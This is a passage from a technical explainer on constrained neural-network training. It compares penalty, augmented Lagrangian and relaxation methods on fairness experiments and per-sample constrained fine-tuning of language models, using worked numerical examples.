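A network can also satisfy this constraint by learning very little. If it gives everybody a probability of 50%, both groups have a loss of 0.693 and the difference is zero. The switching method moved towards this outcome, with the smallest violations but a validation loss of 0.567, compared with 0.406 for the unconstrained network.

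The fixed penalty was sensitive to its coefficient. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 4 increased the validation loss from 0.421 to 0.676, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. The loss stayed between 0.422 and 0.456 across the 12 augmented Lagrangian settings that Kliachkin and colleagues tried. But a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1 did better than several of those settings, halving the average violation from 0.020 to 0.010 without raising the loss above 0.406.

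These tuning runs lasted 30 seconds each on a laptop, so a method with slow steps had less chance to fit the data. Unconstrained training reduced its loss fastest. Stochastic Ghost had the slowest steps because each involves solving four quadratic programs. It was also the hardest to tune.

A second experiment, on data from Virginia, limited differences between five marital-status groups. Unconstrained training exceeded the limit for three of them. The fixed penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke one on the test data. Once tuned, it otherwise performed about as well as the constrained methods. None of the methods has a convergence proof for this kind of problem, which combines ReLU networks with inequality constraints estimated from samples.

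### Fine-tuning language models

Ramirez and colleagues list fairness across 100 subgroups and safety limits for language models among the large-scale uses of Lagrangian training. A safety limit that holds only on average would still permit a few very unsafe responses. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead fine-tunes language models with constraints on individual samples.

If each training example has its own constraint, it also has its own multiplier. This takes little memory, since 100,000 examples need only 100,000 extra numbers. If the constraint is a limit on the example's own loss, the multiplier gives that example more weight, and a step takes about as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. But a multiplier can change only when its example comes up. In a run of three epochs it changes three times, which may be too few to reach the right value. A constraint on separate data, such as a set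 of safety prompts, makes each step slower, because adding a second batch of the same size roughly doubles the work.

These estimates come from the update rules. Measurements that compare constrained and ordinary fine-tuning on both time and accuracy are hard to find, so the loss of fit for language models is uncertain.

### Relaxing a constraint that costs too much

A user may set a limit that no network can meet, or one that can be met only with a very poor fit. Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the limit during training. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives the method for average constraints. With a single constraint, it is to

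minimise L(w) + (β/2) × u², subject to G(w) ≤ u.

Here u is the amount by which training relaxes the limit, and β controls the size of the penalty for relaxing it. The best relaxation for a given multiplier is u = λ/β, so constraints that conflict strongly with the data, and therefore have large multipliers, are relaxed the most. The method adds almost no computation per step.

In the example with loss (w − 3)² and limit w ≤ 1, the relaxation is 4/(2 + β). With β = 38, the limit rises to 1.1 and the loss falls from 4 to 3.61. With β = 2, the limit rises to 2 and the loss falls to 1. Training stops relaxing the limit when a further small increase would add as much to the penalty on the relaxation as it would take off the loss. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses this balance to set limits on the error at different points of a forecast, because tight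 limits may be impossible to meet all at once.

*Every Sample Counts* relaxes the constraints on individual samples in the same way. The squared penalty discourages both large and frequent violations. Letting a small share of samples break the limit would be simpler, but those samples could then break it by any amount.

Boero and colleagues instead cap the multipliers at γ. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ per unit of violation, and it tends to relax the limit for only a few samples. In the example, enforcing the limit requires a multiplier of 4. A cap of 3 therefore gives w = 1.5, while any cap of 4 or more still enforces the limit. In their polynomial fits, the cap produced smoother curves that generalised better. A lower cap also improves their statistical bound, but it allows larger violations.

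Relaxing the constraint turns the method back into a penalty method. In the resilient problem, the lowest possible u is the violation, so the relaxation term becomes (β/2) × max(0, G(w))², the squared penalty from the start of this section. The ceiling likewise corresponds to a penalty of γ × max(0, G(w)). The user still states the limit, and the multipliers show which constraints worsen the fit most. But how far the network may exceed the limit now depends on β or γ, and the original constraint is guaranteed only if the relaxation turns out to be zero.
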